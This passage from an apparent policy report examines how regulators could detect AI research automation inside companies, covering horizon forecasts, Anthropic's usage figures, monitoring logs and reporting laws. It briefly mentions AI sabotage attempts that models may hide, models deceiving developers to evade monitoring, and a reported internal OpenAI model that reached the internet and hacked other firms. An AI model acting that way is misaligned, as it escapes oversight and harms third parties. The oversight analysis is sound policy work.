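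The AI Futures Project has since changed its forecast a great deal. In August 2026 its most bullish member gave even odds that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The group means AI that a company would rather rely on alone than have the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's progress was about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, took this to mean that AI had sped up progress 1.7-fold, which put the real world five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a large speed-up by November was under 4% even in the group's most aggressive model. All the forecasters now expect the superhuman researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development.

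Their methods still give different dates. A model of the feedback from automation gives February 2027 when fitted to METR's estimate, while extending the trend in staff's self-reported productivity gives mid-2028. A regulator who needs a year to respond would be too late if the first date is right, but would have several months to spare if the threshold is crossed in mid-2028.

In this record, forecasts based on recent trends were more accurate than those based on the long-run trend or on an expected sudden jump. But the record covers less than two years and mostly one measure, and these forecasts have not yet been tested on the harder problem of predicting when AI research itself becomes automated.

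### When the trend bends

A straight-line forecast assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If AI speeds up AI research, the doubling time shrinks as models approach a regulator's threshold, and they cross it earlier than forecast.

Suppose each doubling takes *q* times as long as the one before, and the first takes *D* months. The time for *n* doublings is then

*D × (1 − qⁿ) ÷ (1 − q).*

With *D* at 3.6 months, even a 10% change per doubling makes a large difference to the more distant threshold:

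| Each doubling takes | Time to 167 hours | Time to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 10% less time than the last | 8.7 months | 17 months |
| The same time | 9.5 months | 22 months |
| 10% more time than the last | 10 months | 29 months |

The forecast for the work-month depends less on whether doublings get shorter than on the choice of threshold. For the work-year, shorter doublings would leave five months less to prepare. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time than the last, models would pass every threshold, however high, within 36 months. Kwa and colleagues note that an AI able to do any task a person can do would have an infinite time horizon, so horizons must eventually grow faster than exponentially if such a system is ever built. For data up to March 2025, though, METR found that a steady exponential fitted much better than a faster-than-exponential curve.

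Other data suggest how quickly a trend can stop being useful for forecasting. OpenAI recently published the log-perplexity of 13 of its models on OpenAI's own code, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that it fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. Outsiders who had extended the earlier trend would have been wrong from February on, and they could not see the change until OpenAI released the figures months later. The figures do not show the cause, which could include larger training runs, better data or AI's help with research.

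There are also reasons to expect slower growth. Developers increased the computing power behind their leading models at least 10,000-fold between GPT-2 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues doubted that developers could keep up that pace, although better algorithms would make up some of the difference. Some recent gains may also be one-off. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd suggested that Claude Mythos Preview was ahead of trend partly because Anthropic had increased training compute unusually sharply, which it could not keep doing. Training models to act as agents may likewise have produced its easiest gains first.

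Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, splits the feedback loop into three steps. More capable models supply more research labor, the labor adds to total research effort, and the effort produces more capable models. He thinks METR's evidence rules out a shortage of computing power blocking the second step from the outset, because progress has already roughly doubled in speed without hitting that limit. A shortage could still slow research later, and some new algorithms may work only at scales that nobody can yet afford. The third step weakens if ideas get harder to find. Davidson sees the recent speed-up as slight evidence against that, since part of it seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.

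Progress on tests may also not carry over to real work. According to Naam, the 80% horizon for tasks inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations had predicted. If he is right, a forecast could correctly date a test score of 167 hours and still be badly wrong about when research will be automated. Against this, Kwa and colleagues found that models' scores improved about as fast on messier tasks as on tidier ones. But a computer could still score the messy tasks, so the finding is weak evidence about more open-ended research.

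### Safety margins

A company that tests at intervals can miss a crossing that happens between two tests. It can allow for this by setting its trigger below the dangerous level, by as much as models are likely to improve before it can act. The difference is a safety margin. If the company acts immediately on each result, the gap it has to cover is the time between tests:

*trigger horizon = dangerous horizon ÷ 2ⁿ, where n = gap ÷ doubling time.*

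Suppose the dangerous level is 167 hours and the company tests every six months. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the number of doublings between tests, *n*, is 1.67 and 2ⁿ is 3.2, so the trigger should be at about 53 hours. With a doubling time of seven months, it could be at 92 hours.

A margin based on the old trend is therefore too small for the new one. If the company had set its trigger at 92 hours, a model scoring just below that would not set it off. At the current pace, later models would reach 167 hours in about three months, halfway to the next test. The company would have to test about twice as often to keep the 92-hour trigger.

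The gap also has to include the time it takes to act on the result. In the Heron example, eight months passed before the regulator learned of a test result, and a regulator with a rule already drafted needed another four to act. Even if the company tested continuously, a 12-month gap at the current pace would put the trigger at about 17 hours, which the best public models have already passed.

Progress also comes in jumps, because companies train new models one at a time. Claude Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 and had more than twice its horizon, whereas a doubling time of 3.6 months would have meant an increase of about 60%. The measured horizon may also be too low. For Opus 4.5, the top of METR's confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate. Allowing for an error of that size would lower the 53-hour trigger to 23 hours.

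Some safeguards need a far larger margin. Clymer and colleagues wrote that most of the safety practices they recommended would take more than two years to prepare. At the current pace, time horizons double 6.7 times in two years, growing by a factor of about 100. To be ready for a model with a 167-hour horizon, a company would have had to start when horizons were around an hour and a half. OpenAI's o3 reached that level in April 2025, the month the paper came out.

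## Signs of research automation inside AI companies

Once a company's staff start using a model for research, the company's records show what the model does in practice, whereas test scores and forecasts only indicate what it could do. These records are the evidence that a deployment milestone has been reached, and outsiders see them only if the company shares them.

### The records that internal use leaves

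Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, describes how Claude found out why a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text about the problem and access to the computing cluster. Claude checked the running jobs, tested one setting at a time, found the debugging flag that caused the crashes and confirmed a fix. Claude took about two hours to do work that would have taken a person two or three days.

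An AI agent that does research work inside a company leaves several records. The agent's log lists its commands and their results. The code repository stores each change, called a commit, and often who or what wrote it. The access system records the agent's permission to use the cluster, and the accounting system records the chip-hours it used. Staff time and headcount change more slowly. An engineer who no longer looks for bugs does other work that week, but the company may not change its hiring for months.

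IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news article on figures that Anthropic released in September, reports that the company's logs covered more than a billion agent decisions in August alone. One monitoring system checks actions before agents carry them out, and it blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 that month. Another reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to a human reviewer. People therefore read very little of the raw logs, and Anthropic often uses Claude to summarize the rest.

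### How long staff use a model before release

At the 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues wrote up, an employee of a leading company described using internal AI tools to build about a thousand practice environments for training future models, far more than he could have made himself. Outsiders can usually establish only a lower bound on the time between an AI system's first internal use and its release.

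Anthropic polled 130 research staff about Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026 and released the model in April. Staff need some time with a model before they can judge it, so the gap between internal use and release was probably several weeks. The gap can be much longer. For GPT-4, it was six months.

Even a short gap between a company's internal and public models matters at the current pace. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, an internal model that is one month ahead has a horizon about 20% longer than that of the public model outsiders can test. With a six-month gap, the internal model's horizon would be about three times as long.

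### Fourteen metrics

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose four groups of metrics, 14 in total, for tracking research automation and its effects. They rate each metric by how easily someone could collect it (feasibility) and how reluctant a company might be to share it (sensitivity).

| Group | Metric | Feasibility | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | AI performance on research tasks | High | Low |
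| | AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Share of staged sabotage that oversight catches | Low to moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Tests for misaligned behavior | High | Low to moderate |
| | Fall in computing power needed for a given score | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
| Surveys | Staff views on AI use and productivity | High | Low |
| | AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |
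| Operations | How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| | Defects in AI-made work | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| | Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Organization | Headcount and spread of performance | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| | Division of computing power among uses | Moderate to high | High |
| | Computing's share of research spending | High | Moderate |
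| | What AI may do without human approval | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |

**Experiments** are the only group of signs that outside evaluators could largely produce themselves, given access to the model. Standard tests take days or weeks. Comparisons with human teams take longer because someone has to recruit skilled participants. If people working with AI do better than AI alone, people still add something. This is evidence that human review helps if the person mainly checks the AI's output, but not if the person and the AI split the work and never interact.

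A company can test its oversight by telling an AI system to sabotage an experiment and counting how often monitoring catches the attempt. This doesn't measure how likely a model is to attempt sabotage unprompted. Efficiency gains are direct evidence of progress, but they don't show whether AI, better data or larger training runs caused it. Efficiency has doubled if reaching a given score takes half as much computing power as it did a year earlier.

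**Surveys** rely on what staff report, and a company could run one in a few days. Answers change as the novelty of AI tools wears off and staff expect more from them. Surveys also miss tasks that AI has taken over so completely that researchers no longer consider them part of the job. For high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run, the company could add a short questionnaire to the existing approval form. The answers would then be ready on the day of the decision, though staff might play down AI's contribution to protect their reputations.

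**Operational metrics** come from tools and logs that the company controls. Time-tracking software could produce weekly figures on how researchers spend their time, and a shift from writing code to reviewing AI's output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would miss time a researcher spends thinking on the way home. Defect counts take longer to compile, since some errors in an analysis surface only long after publication. A company could report a sabotage attempt by a model within days of finding it, but the number of reported attempts will be too low if models hide them.

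**Organizational metrics** mostly use data that finance and personnel departments already have, so monthly reporting looks practical, but they are easy to misread. Suppose a company spends $6 billion on computing for research and $2 billion on staff and everything else, so computing is 75% of the total. If chip prices rise by a third, computing costs $8 billion and its share rises to 80% without any change in automation. Permission lists can also mislead, because a rule may require human approval that people give without checking what they are approving.

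Only two of the 14 metrics, test results and staff surveys, have a low sensitivity rating. Companies already publish both fairly often. Metrics of how far AI has taken over decisions, computing power and permissions are harder to get, although the records for some of them already exist.

### Which signs come first

Chan, Padarath and colleagues warn that many of their metrics lag, because they measure automation that has already happened. But some of the metrics change earlier than others, so a regulator worried about the pace of progress could still get some warning from them.

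Changes in agents' permissions should be among the earliest signs, because a company has to let agents launch training runs before they can launch any. Computing plans also come early, since a large training run needs months of planning and reserved hardware. A planned shift of chips toward internal agents would appear in the budget before the agents used those chips. How researchers spend their time, the size of the tasks they hand to agents, and defects in AI-made work change along with use of the agents. These signs precede faster research only if research takes time to speed up after use changes.

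Headcount is a poor early sign of research automation. Toner and colleagues note that a company could sideline employees before its hiring and firing patterns change. Headcount may even rise, because people become more valuable while they do the work that AI still cannot. Efficiency gains measure progress itself, so they confirm a speed-up but give little warning of one.

Near full automation, small changes in these metrics can mean large changes in research speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI does its share *p* of the work instantly, the overall speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − *p*). A rise in *p* from 26% to 31% increases the speed-up from about 1.35 to 1.45, while a rise from 90% to 95% doubles it from 10 to 20. A trigger that requires a large rise in the automated share could therefore miss the largest increases in speed.

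The workshop's priorities overlap with the 14 metrics. Toner and colleagues rate three indicators as especially valuable and easy to collect now: the length of tasks that AI can complete, direct measurements of research progress, and researchers' own impressions. They also place a high value on the size and sophistication of the tasks that staff delegate, which is harder to measure. Possible measures include how often people step in and the share of improvements for which an AI would deserve to be first author.

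They rate the gap between internal and released models as easy to report. The gap may also be a sign of research automation, because a company that depends on its best model for research has a reason to keep it from rivals for longer. It would also be useful to know how much computing power goes to experiments designed by AI compared with those designed by people. This would show how far managers trust AI to choose what to study, which is one of the last parts of research that people still control.

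### What companies have published

The most direct figures are in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on 17 September 2026. News coverage, including *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026), focused on the 26 percent figure. Claude "leads" a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and people only supervise.

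According to IT之家, Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI was involved. A separate copy of Claude then graded the tasks on the research group Epoch AI's scale, which runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. In August, Claude led about 26% of the work and was at least a collaborator in more than 90%. None of the work was fully autonomous.

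The 26% figure had been under 1% in February, and Chan, Winter and colleagues give 1% for March. Such a jump could happen without a sudden change in Claude's abilities, because the figure counts only work above a cutoff. If AI's role in many tasks grows steadily and they reach the cutoff at about the same time, the figure rises sharply. A regulator would get earlier warning from the share of work at each level than from the share at the top levels alone.

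The index has other weaknesses. Claude graded its own role, so the same blind spot could affect both the investigation and the grading. If Anthropic keeps using July's list of tasks, the index will miss new work that only people can do and will overstate automation. A regulator also cannot put 26% into the speed-up formula without knowing whether the index weights tasks by working time.

By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80% of the lines of code merged into the company's production software in May. LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026) reports 90%, citing the documents for the company's share offering in October. The higher figure may not reflect growth, since Anthropic had already explained that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more also counted scripts and experimental code.

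The typical Anthropic engineer also merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If up to 20% of that code was not attributed to Claude, that portion could be as much as 1.6 times an engineer's entire daily output in 2024. Engineers who mostly direct and review agents are unlikely to be typing more than before, so it probably includes automatically generated files and lines by Claude that the tracking missed, both of which Anthropic mentions.

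Even a perfect count of code would not measure research progress. AI makes it easy to produce code of little value, which is why Redwood Research, an AI safety group, guessed in 2025 that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that an engineer estimated would have taken a person four years. But this work had long been postponed and might otherwise never have been done, so the fixes didn't save researchers four years of work. Anthropic also found that human review of code had become a bottleneck.

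Other data in the same article concern work closer to research. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude succeeded without correction in 76% of sessions in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier, although another Claude judged whether it had succeeded. Anthropic also picked 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked models to suggest a better next step. Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion was better than the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview's was better 64% of the time. Choosing these moments favored the models because the researchers had done badly in them. In 127 cases where the researcher had chosen well, models did better only about 20% of the time.

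In a separate experiment, agents worked on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best expected results, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The agents' method also didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models. This is good evidence that AI can carry out research when the results can be clearly scored, but weaker evidence that it can set a research agenda.

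AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research computing power in the week of 13–20 July, and safety work used about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The 12% is consistent with the 26%, because writing a program needs far less computing power than training a large model. For the same reason, the 6% may understate the effort spent on safety. These figures cover only one week, so they can't show a trend.

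OpenAI has released a different kind of measurement, the length of internal tasks that its models complete at a given success rate. Naam used these data to argue that tests exaggerate how ready models are for real work. The data show how difficult a task OpenAI could delegate with reasonable confidence, but not how much of its research it delegates.

Anthropic published its August figure within about seven weeks of the start of that month, and its July computing figures after about two months. Reporting at that speed would help in the Heron example. Heron's 30% share of research came eight months before progress doubled, but six months of lags left the regulator only two months of warning. If the company sent its usage figures straight to the regulator within a month, and the regulator didn't wait for the safety committee, the regulator would have seven months of warning, just enough for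 the seven-month emergency rule.

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic's August 2026 risk report described research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The 26% usage figure was published in September, seven weeks before METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but the acceleration may have begun before September.

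### What outsiders can infer

Without a company's cooperation, outsiders can observe some of its research inputs and outputs. Large purchases of computing power appear in suppliers' financial filings, but often only as part of a total. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* finds that Anthropic's two biggest arrangements, with Google and Amazon, are never listed separately. Satellite images and power connections can help outsiders estimate a data center's size. None of these sources shows whether the chips serve customers, train a model or run automated researchers.

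Growth in the computing power a company uses for research is an ambiguous sign of automation, even when outsiders can detect it. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test their ideas. So the growth could be a result of automation as well as a separate cause of faster progress.

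Job advertisements and LinkedIn profiles give a rough picture of hiring, with the same weaknesses as internal headcount. The time between model releases is easy to track, and shorter gaps may mean faster research. But if a company starts keeping its best models for internal use, releases could slow even as research speeds up.

Leaks vary in quality. An unnamed contact at Anthropic told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI would surpass human researchers within nine months. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s Index Does Not Test Whether AI Will Beat Researchers* (2026) points out that the contact gave no details of the model, the test or the evidence. Such a tip might justify asking the company for data, but it couldn't support a binding measure. Whistleblowers could supply documents, but most legal protections cover reports of illegal conduct, as Toner and colleagues note, and rapid automation of research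 may be legal. They suggest that governments consider collecting intelligence on foreign companies outside their reach.

Only an evaluator with inside access can connect these pieces. Logs, computing records and staff interviews would let them check whether agents did the work, whether the agents' ideas succeeded and how much people corrected. The answer may still be uncertain. METR found that much of the confidential evidence at Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and both METR's researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it.

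### Secrecy and confidential reporting

Companies have a commercial reason to keep this evidence private. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share-offering document to mean that recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors, is the core of its business plan. In his reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If he is right, details of how its agents do research would be among its most valuable secrets.

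Secrecy may also serve the public, because if a published technique sped up research everywhere, regulators would have less time to respond to every company. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers". But Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described recursive self-improvement as potentially dangerous if researchers don't share information about it.

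The argument for secrecy is much stronger for methods than for measurements. A regulator can learn that agents lead 26% of a company's research without learning how they do it. Toner and colleagues suggest detailed reports to government and general ones to the public. Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose that four metrics be reported confidentially, perhaps with industry totals published: AI's part in high-stakes decisions, subversion attempts, the division of computing power, and computing's share of spending.

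When only a few companies report, industry-wide figures protect each company's data less than they seem to. If three companies report an average, each can subtract its own figure and learn the average of the other two. An average can also hide one company that is far ahead. Industry-wide figures may be good enough for public debate, but a regulator with a company-specific trigger needs each company's figures.

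In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that AI companies regularly disclose how they use their computing power, with an independent auditor verifying the disclosures. The company would log the type, user, model and chip-hours of each workload, but publish only the share of computing that goes to each broad use, such as serving customers or capabilities research. A company determined to cheat could defeat the basic version. Larsen and Dean think further safeguards could keep the error around 6%. The log would also separate internal use of models from customers' use, which is the more relevant split for research automation.

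Someone still has to decide what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, expect companies to relabel their work if a rule restricts it. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than miss work that speeds up AI. That makes sense for a limit on computing power, but in a warning system it would produce more false alarms.

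Mandatory reporting could also have a drawback. Some participants with government experience at the 2025 workshop said that companies were already willing to share information informally, and that a strict legal duty might give company lawyers more control over what staff can tell officials. Anthropic plans to host evaluators from several outside organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. This might avoid part of the problem, because the evaluators could monitor these metrics continuously without waiting for the company to write a report.

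## What companies must report about internal use, and when

A regulator without an evaluator inside a company depends on what the law requires the company to report. As of December 2026, the main reporting duties come from California, New York and the European Union. None of the three requires a company to report how much of its research is done by AI. They require reports on risks, incidents and released models, and a regulator may learn something about research automation from these.

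### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Such a company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The default is every three months, but the company can set another "reasonable schedule" by informing the office in writing.

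"Catastrophic risk" here covers only a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped control. Research automation belongs in the summary only if the company thinks it makes such an incident more likely. A company whose use of AI in research had grown as steeply as Anthropic's did in 2026 could honestly tell California that its catastrophic risk was low and leave out the figures on that growth.

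The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law. SB 53 requires the office to review incident reports but not the summaries. The public gets a safety framework, in which the company explains how it manages risks from internal use, and a transparency report when the company deploys a model. But SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only staff use needs no transparency report.

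*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, criticizes the law for lacking verification. The maximum penalty is also small, at $1 million per violation, or 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the main duties cover.

Companies have some room to decide which internal models to include. SB 53 requires a framework to address catastrophic risk from internal use, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet its duties in California and the EU. The framework covers externally deployed models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks from circumventing oversight. OpenAI's wording thus includes only the internal risk that the law lists as one example, although the company also has an older framework that sometimes goes beyond the legal requirements.

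New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, requires the same summaries but gives the state more control. A company needs the agreement of a new office in the Department of Financial Services to report on any schedule other than quarterly. The office may pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas SB 53 expressly allows this only for incident and whistleblower reports. The office may also consider additional reporting requirements, so it could probably ask for usage figures without a new law.

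That office is only just starting work. It got its first full-time employee in September (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026) and opened its registration portal on 10 November (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week later, New York's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026). An Illinois law, SB 315, also starts in 2027, according to the Chip Dispatch article.

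### The European Union

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two US states. The developer must notify the European Commission of such a model. The Commission learns from the notice that a large model exists, but not how much research the model does.

The Code of Practice, a voluntary way to comply with the Act, provides more detail. CSET explains that regulators assume a company that follows the Code meets its legal obligations. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission can enforce the rules from 2 August 2026, for example by requesting information or access to a model.

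The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, which gives the text of the Code, lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. The Code also requires companies to send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report describing how they have used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. The report must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. This reporting duty is the one most closely related to research automation in these three sets of rules. But a company can meet it with a description, without reporting the share of work that AI does or estimating any speed-up.

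The Model Report is due when the company puts the model on the EU market. For its most capable public models, the company must then send an update at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, tendencies and access to tools haven't changed, or if it will release a more capable model within a month. A company acting in good faith can take 15 extra business days if it sends an interim report straight away.

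The Code therefore covers unreleased models only partly. Companies that sign it promise to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release, but they don't have to submit a Model Report until release. If Heron's developer never released Heron, it would never have to submit a report on it. The AI Office might still learn of Heron from the report on an older public model, if the company planned to use Heron to improve that model.

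### How long a jump could go unreported

The table compares regular reports with incident reports. The last column shows how long the authority could remain unaware of a sudden rise in internal automation if the company met every deadline.

| Duty and recipient | What sets it off | What the company reports | Deadline | Public access | Longest delay for a jump in automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
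| SB 53 summary, to California's Office of Emergency Services | The schedule | Assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | Every 3 months, or the company's own reasonable schedule | None | 6 months with quarterly assessments and reports; otherwise no fixed limit |
| SB 53 incident report, to the same office | Deaths, injuries, catastrophic harm or dangerous deception by a model | Date, description and any link to internal use | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Anonymized yearly summary | No limit |
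| RAISE summary, to New York's new office (from 2027) | The schedule | As in California | Every 3 months, or a schedule the office accepts | None | As in California |
| RAISE incident report, to the same office (from 2027) | As in California | As in California | 72 hours; 24 hours as in California | Anonymized yearly summary | No limit |
| EU Model Report, to the AI Office | Release, a material change or six months passing | Risks, tests, uses and development plans | By release, then every 6 months for top models | A summary, where needed to manage risk | Nearly 8 months for a changed public model; no limit for an internal one |
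| EU incident report, to the AI Office and national authorities | Serious harm or a serious security breach | Harm, chain of events and response | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | None required | No limit |

The six-month figure for the state laws comes from two waiting periods:

*longest delay = time between assessments + time between reports.*

A company that assesses its internal use every quarter might do so on 1 January, and AI might take over a large part of its research the next day. The company would find the change at its next assessment, on 1 April. If it had sent its quarterly summary the day before, it would not report the change until the end of June, almost six months after it happened. The delay would be up to three months if the company assessed each change immediately, and up to 15 months if it made assessments yearly. Neither state law fixes how often a company must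 make them.

In the EU, the company could wait almost six months after an update, use the exemption for a release less than a month away, and then take the 15 extra business days, for a total of about 7.7 months. At the current pace, time horizons would more than quadruple in that time. The six-month rule also has a gap, because it depends on changes in the model. If staff give an unchanged model more of the research, the company must provide an update only when the new use seriously undermines its case that the risk is acceptable, and then only within a "reasonable" time.

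These schedules could determine whether a regulator can act on Heron in time. Heron's share of the company's research reaches 30% in June. If the company finishes assessing this in July and files at the end of each quarter, California receives the report in late September, about four months before the pace of progress doubles. That would be just enough time for a regulator that had already drafted a rule. The EU would receive its Model Report when Heron is released in November, at most three months before the doubling. Both dates assume that the company chooses to mention the 30%.

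### Why incident reports miss gradual automation

Incident deadlines are much shorter, but they start only when something goes wrong, so they can't be relied on for early warning. Under the two state laws, an incident means death or injury after someone tampers with or steals a model, death or injury from loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized. It can also mean that a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A rise in the share of a company's research done by agents, say from 5% in one quarter to 30% in the next, is not an incident, even if nobody outside the company knows about it.

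Incident reporting rules can miss failures during automated research. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, a report from the think tank Institute for Progress, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) describe a recent case in which an internal OpenAI model reached the open internet and hacked into other companies' systems. They conclude that neither state law would have required OpenAI to disclose it. The EU Code is broader, since it requires a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt.

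The law could set a reporting deadline for gradual change by fixing a threshold in advance. For example, a company might have 15 days to report a measurement showing that AI leads a quarter of its research. If the company measured this share monthly, the report would come at most about six weeks after AI reached the threshold.

### What has changed since the first laws

In January 2026 CSET, the Washington center that held the 2025 workshop, found that early transparency mandates did not focus on indicators of research automation. Outsiders relied almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases for what they knew. In August, Fist and colleagues found that companies still had almost no duty to publish data on AI capabilities or on their automation of research, and that neither state law specifically addressed automated research.

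New York's amendment didn't change that, although the new office might by using its power to add reporting requirements. The governor signed the amendment in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The EU's questions about using models to build models are a partial exception to CSET's finding, but they date from 2025. So the law has barely changed in a year of rapid automation.

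### Channels outside the reporting laws

Some governments learn more by agreement than by law. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading models although it has no regulation to enforce. In the United States, Fist and colleagues mention a government program that gives 30 days of early access to new models so that defenders can find and fix software flaws. For a model like Heron, that access would begin months after internal use did. Fist and colleagues also recommend that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, place staff inside the companies. That could cut the disclosure lag to days, but a company could end the arrangement at any time.

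Securities filings can incidentally reveal research automation. A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors what could affect its business, and that may include AI's role in its research. The 90% figure for AI-written code at Anthropic came from its share-offering documents. Anyone can read such filings, and a company that misleads investors faces legal risk. But the timing depends on when the company raises money, the content depends on what matters to investors, and a company that stays private may file nothing.

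SB 53 strengthened whistleblower protection in California. It bars retaliation against some employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" from catastrophic risk to the attorney general, federal authorities or suitable people in the company, even if the conduct they report is legal. It covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who watches agents take over a team's experiments would usually fall outside it. An older state law protects other staff who report violations. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

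### Proposals for mandatory reporting

The US government came close to requiring AI developers to report regularly in 2024. It used the Defense Production Act, a law that lets it demand information from industry, to collect data from them privately. That September it proposed a rule to make the reporting permanent, but it never finalized it.

Fist and colleagues describe newer bills in Congress. One of them, the FRONTIER Act from July 2026, would require companies to send the Department of Commerce periodic confidential summaries of risks from internal use, and to report incidents within 72 hours. It would extend the state model to the whole country but keep its main weakness, which is that the summaries need not include any figures on automation.

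The AI Incident Reporting Act, from June, would go further by making a capability milestone reportable. It would require a report when an internal model has shown, "when unprompted", that it can materially accelerate or automate AI research. But that wording could exclude the most common case, in which staff tell agents to do the research. It also leaves open how much acceleration is "material", so two companies with the same data could reach different answers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* finds no consensus on which signals should prompt closer monitoring, so any law that named them would have to do so without expert agreement.

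Companies object that reports on a fixed schedule take up safety staff's time even when little has changed, and that a single company may soon owe similar documents to several states, the EU and the federal government. This objection is fair for long risk assessments but weaker for a handful of usage and computing figures, which companies can draw largely from records they already keep.

Confidentiality is a more serious concern. Fist and colleagues think it is manageable, because leading companies in the US and China probably know most of the industry-wide technical facts already, and because the public interest in each company's automation is so great. They would make an exception for new breakthroughs. Even so, they would have companies publish automation metrics voluntarily, and would limit legal mandates for public disclosure to risk management. This avoids forcing companies to reveal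 trade secrets, but it lets a company stop publishing just when its figures become alarming. Requiring companies to report the figures confidentially to government would close that gap.

Every additional recipient also makes a leak more likely. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) suggests that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. A leak of the EU's Model Report, which companies must submit almost unredacted, could reveal planned techniques. A leak of the share of research that AI leads would reveal much less, but no law requires companies to report that share.

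## Measuring how much AI speeds up researchers

How much more research a company gets done because of AI depends on *researcher uplift*, the factor by which AI multiplies a researcher's useful output. A regulator could not work out this increase just from knowing how much of the company's research AI does. Estimates of uplift for Anthropic's staff in the spring of 2026 range from about 1.5 to 4, partly because people use "uplift" for different quantities.

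### One engineer, four answers

METR (2026) illustrates the problem with the example of a software engineer who writes documents, which take an hour each, and program changes, which take five hours each. In a ten-hour day split evenly between the two, the engineer finishes five documents and one program change. Then AI cuts the time for a program change to one hour but doesn't change the time for a document. The engineer still splits the day evenly and now finishes five of each.

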